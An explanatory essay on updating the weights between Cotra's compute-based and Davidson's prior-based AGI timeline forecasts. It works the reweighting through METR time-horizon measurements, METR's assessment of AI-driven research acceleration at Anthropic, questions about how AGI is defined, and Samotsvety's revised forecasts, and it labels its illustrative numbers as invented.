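Davidson warns against setting the initial weights with the outcome in mind. A forecaster who gives the aggressive rule an initial weight of 20% because it predicted AGI too early, and then lowers that weight because AGI has not arrived, has penalised the rule twice. Epoch AI's staff gave their weights in 2023, knowing that AGI had not arrived, so those weights already reflect the years up to then and only evidence from later years should change them.

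### If 2050 passes without arrival

The staff gave Cotra's compute model 0.50 and Davidson's prior 0.28, or 64% and 36% after rescaling. Suppose that 2050 ends without advanced AI. Cotra's forecast gave that outcome a 53% chance and Davidson's gave it 89%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives:

- Cotra: 0.50 × 0.53 = 0.265
- Davidson: 0.28 × 0.89 = 0.249

After rescaling, the weights are about 52% for Cotra's forecast and 48% for Davidson's. If advanced AI has not arrived by 2050, Cotra's forecast implies a 58% chance that it arrives by 2100 (31/53), and Davidson's implies 10% (9/89). The combined probability is 35% with the revised weights, compared with 41% if the weights stay at 64% and 36%.

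The forecaster could also have reached 35% without revising the weights herself. Her original average gave a 34% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 and a 57% chance that it arrives by 2100. If it has not arrived by 2050, 66 points of probability remain, and 23 of them fall before 2100, which gives 23/66, or 35%. If she averages the two curves once and afterwards only removes the years that have passed and rescales the rest, the weights update automatically. She makes Alex's mistake only if she goes back to the two separate forecasts in 2050, removes the past years from each, and averages them again with the old weights.

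| No arrival by the end of | Chance of this in Cotra's forecast | Chance of this in Davidson's forecast | Revised weight on Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 92% | 94% | 64% |
| 2050 | 53% | 89% | 52% |
| 2100 | 22% | 80% | 33% |

The weights change slowly while advanced AI fails to arrive, because neither model gives that outcome a very low probability. Cotra's forecast gave a better than even chance that advanced AI would not arrive by 2050. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, the weight on her model falls by about half a percentage point. Even at the end of the century, non-arrival would be only 3.6 times as probable under Davidson's forecast as under hers.

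The arrival of advanced AI would change the weights far more. Cotra gives a 39% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2050 and Davidson gives 5%, so arrival in that period would raise Cotra's weight to about 93%, although the forecast would no longer be needed by then.

Each forecast's own probabilities also change as years pass without AGI. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% once 2025 ends without it. This implies that about 3.6 of the original 8 points lay in the years 2021 to 2025, since (8.0 − 3.6)/(100 − 3.6) is 4.6%. On his figures, there was a 96% chance that AGI would not arrive in those five years.

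### Evidence that the prior excludes

The weights could change much faster if they also responded to evidence about what AI systems can do, which Davidson's rules exclude. Suppose recent progress is five times as likely if the compute model is sound as it is if the model is unsound. Then the odds on the model rise from 1.8 to 8.9, its weight rises from 64% to 90%, and the probability of arrival by 2050 rises from 34% to 43%. The factor of five is invented, and the table shows the effect of other factors.

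| How much likelier the evidence is if the compute model is sound | Weight on the compute model | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 47% | 28% |
| Equally likely | 64% | 34% |
| 2 times | 78% | 39% |
| 5 times | 90% | 43% |
| 20 times | 97% | 46% |

Neither forecast supplies the factor, so the forecaster has to judge for herself how surprising the observed progress would be in each case.

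However strong the evidence, the figures in the last column also cannot exceed 47%, the compute model's own forecast. This is awkward because progress faster than Cotra assumed is a reason to expect AI earlier than her model does, and shifting weight between the two forecasts cannot account for that.

A forecaster can remove the ceiling by splitting the case where the compute model is wrong into two, one where it is too optimistic and one where it is too cautious. The earlier example gave a 64% chance that the model is sound, an 18% chance that it is too optimistic and an 18% chance that it is too cautious. The chance of arrival by 2050 was 11% in the too-optimistic case and an invented 70% in the too-cautious case. Fast progress should favour the too-cautious case most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast progress is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is too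 optimistic, and five times as likely if it is too cautious.

- too optimistic: 0.18 × 1 = 0.18
- sound: 0.64 × 3 = 1.92
- too cautious: 0.18 × 5 = 0.90

The products add up to 3, so the new weights are 6%, 64% and 30%. The weight on the compute model hasn't changed, yet the probability of arrival by 2050 rises from 45% to 52%. The forecast therefore depends on which of the three cases the evidence favours, and asking only whether the compute model is doing well would miss this change.

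### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of recent progress come from METR. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's success rate from the time a task takes humans. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The name misleads people, because the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

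METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to the chart in August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 2.3 hours to 40 hours in 15 months is about four doublings, which is close to that rate, although METR added much longer tasks in between.

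METR's horizon estimates have become less certain as they have grown. Its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. It said the estimates had become more sensitive to such modelling choices because models were completing most of the available tasks. By contrast, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

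A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In this reanalysis, longer tasks are barely harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily above that range. So moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the growth since GPT-5, all of it above 30 minutes, is more impressive than equally fast growth at shorter lengths.

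Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. Unless each step is the same amount of improvement, we can't call progress exponential or say that one model is a bigger leap than another. A forecaster can still use the trend, but she should base her likelihoods on particular achievements, such as completing a task that takes a week, and avoid reading much into the shape of the curve.

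### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In the second half of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the estimate was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

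The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

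The finding is hard to turn into a change in the weights. It is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but Cotra's 2020 model has no term for AI that speeds up AI research. A doubling of the pace that growth in compute cannot explain therefore supports the view that her model puts advanced AI too late, and gives little support to the model as she built it.

How far a forecaster should move also depends on what they already expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he changed his forecast only slightly, because he had already made the major changes. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra, who now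 works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### Reasons to discount the evidence

Most of these measurements use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers target these fields, and automatic checking makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. A fourth test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure. Epoch AI also warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

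In its November update, METR tested that concern by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real research is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They therefore completed about half of the two-to-four-hour research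 tasks, while METR's chart shows agents completing half of tasks that take a working week, which is more than ten times as long.

Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can do, and that OpenAI's internal figures at an 80% success rate fell further behind those extrapolations between June and October. His argument is a strong reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of real work, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since the success rate on OpenAI's own tasks doubled in seven months.

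Other people expect progress to slow for reasons that don't show up in current scores. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander says a global compute shortage around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms depend heavily on compute. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a major obstacle at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it said it had little confidence in that conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

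Expectations have also swung quickly. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that AI would probably need a large, trend-breaking advance to automate all AI research before 2028. A year later, METR found that the pace of progress at one company had roughly doubled. This speedup is well short of full automation, but it shows that a single year's evidence can't settle much.

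### Does the evidence justify a factor of five?

The time horizons, the benchmark index and the acceleration at Anthropic all rest largely on the same kind of progress, in coding and other checkable work. If each is 1.7 times as likely when the compute model is sound as when it isn't, a forecaster who treats them as separate pieces of evidence would multiply the three factors and get about five (4.9). If they amount to one piece of evidence, the factor is 1.7, the weight on the compute model rises to only 75%, and the probability of arrival by 2050 rises to 38%.

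The failures at judgement should then lower the factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such failures have a 50% chance of lasting until late 2026 if the compute model is sound and a 70% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is about 0.7, which reduces the factor from 1.7 to about 1.2. The weight ends near 68%, slightly above where it started.

A factor of one to two is easier to defend than five for judging whether Cotra's model is sound. The evidence is stronger against the view that AI will make little further progress for decades, and in favour of the view that her dates are too late. Astral Codex Ten argues that they are too late, noting that her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought the model overconfident because it used single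 values for the rates at which computation and algorithms improve. Allowing for errors in those rates would have widened its range of dates and put more probability on early arrival.

### "No AGI yet" depends on the definition

Reweighting for non-arrival assumes that people can tell whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models show how unclear that can be. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it solves extremely hard problems but found that it struggles to work out what the user wants.

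Both descriptions can be accurate, and their significance depends on the target:

- A system that misunderstands ordinary requests is not AGI in Davidson's sense, however good it is at mathematics.
- Cotra's 2022 standard for TAI was the automation of most AI research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and OpenAI describes people as still central to its research, so this has not happened either, though it looks much closer.
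- Some forecasters use a hard version of the Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to unmask the machine. A system might fail that test long after it had transformed the economy.

If a forecaster decided that Astra is AGI, the weight on Cotra's model would rise only from 64% to about 70%, because Cotra and Davidson gave nearly equal chances of arrival by 2030 (8% and 6%). The decision would affect the rest of the forecast much more, since AGI would already have arrived.

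The definition of AGI also has to stay the same from year to year. If people raise the standard whenever a system comes close to it, every year will count as a failure whatever AI can do. Those failures would not be evidence that AGI is hard to build, but the reweighting would still lower the compute model's weight because of them.

### Forecasters who changed their weights

The forecasts of Samotsvety, a team with strong results in forecasting contests, are an example of such a change. The team earlier gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. In January 2023, eight of its members made new forecasts, defining AGI by the hard version of the Turing test. Their average forecast was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median year of 2041 (Samotsvety, 2023). The team described its old figures as "a bit lower", but its probability of AGI by the early 2040s had risen from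 about a third to about a half.

The team had moved towards what it called more direct considerations, such as how AI might progress year by year and the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan, though some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule. Members had also spent more time using the latest systems and considering whether the arguments they heard were a biased selection. Epoch AI thought the shift from outside to inside views was a large part of why the forecast dates had moved earlier.

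The team didn't revise its forecast in the way Davidson recommends, because it didn't say how well each approach had predicted anything. Moving weight between Davidson's prior and Cotra's model can't explain the change either. Interpolating between the published figures gives a probability by 2042 of about 9% for Davidson and 31% for Cotra, so no weighted average of the two can exceed 31%. The team's old forecast was already at that limit and its new one was far above it, so the members must have been using inside views with earlier dates than Cotra's.

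The Samotsvety forecasters also disagreed. Their probabilities of advanced AI by 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%, and their median years from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety cautioned that forecasters who take AI seriously may have been more likely to take part. The group's good record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, so it provides little evidence about whether the team was right to rely less on the outside view.
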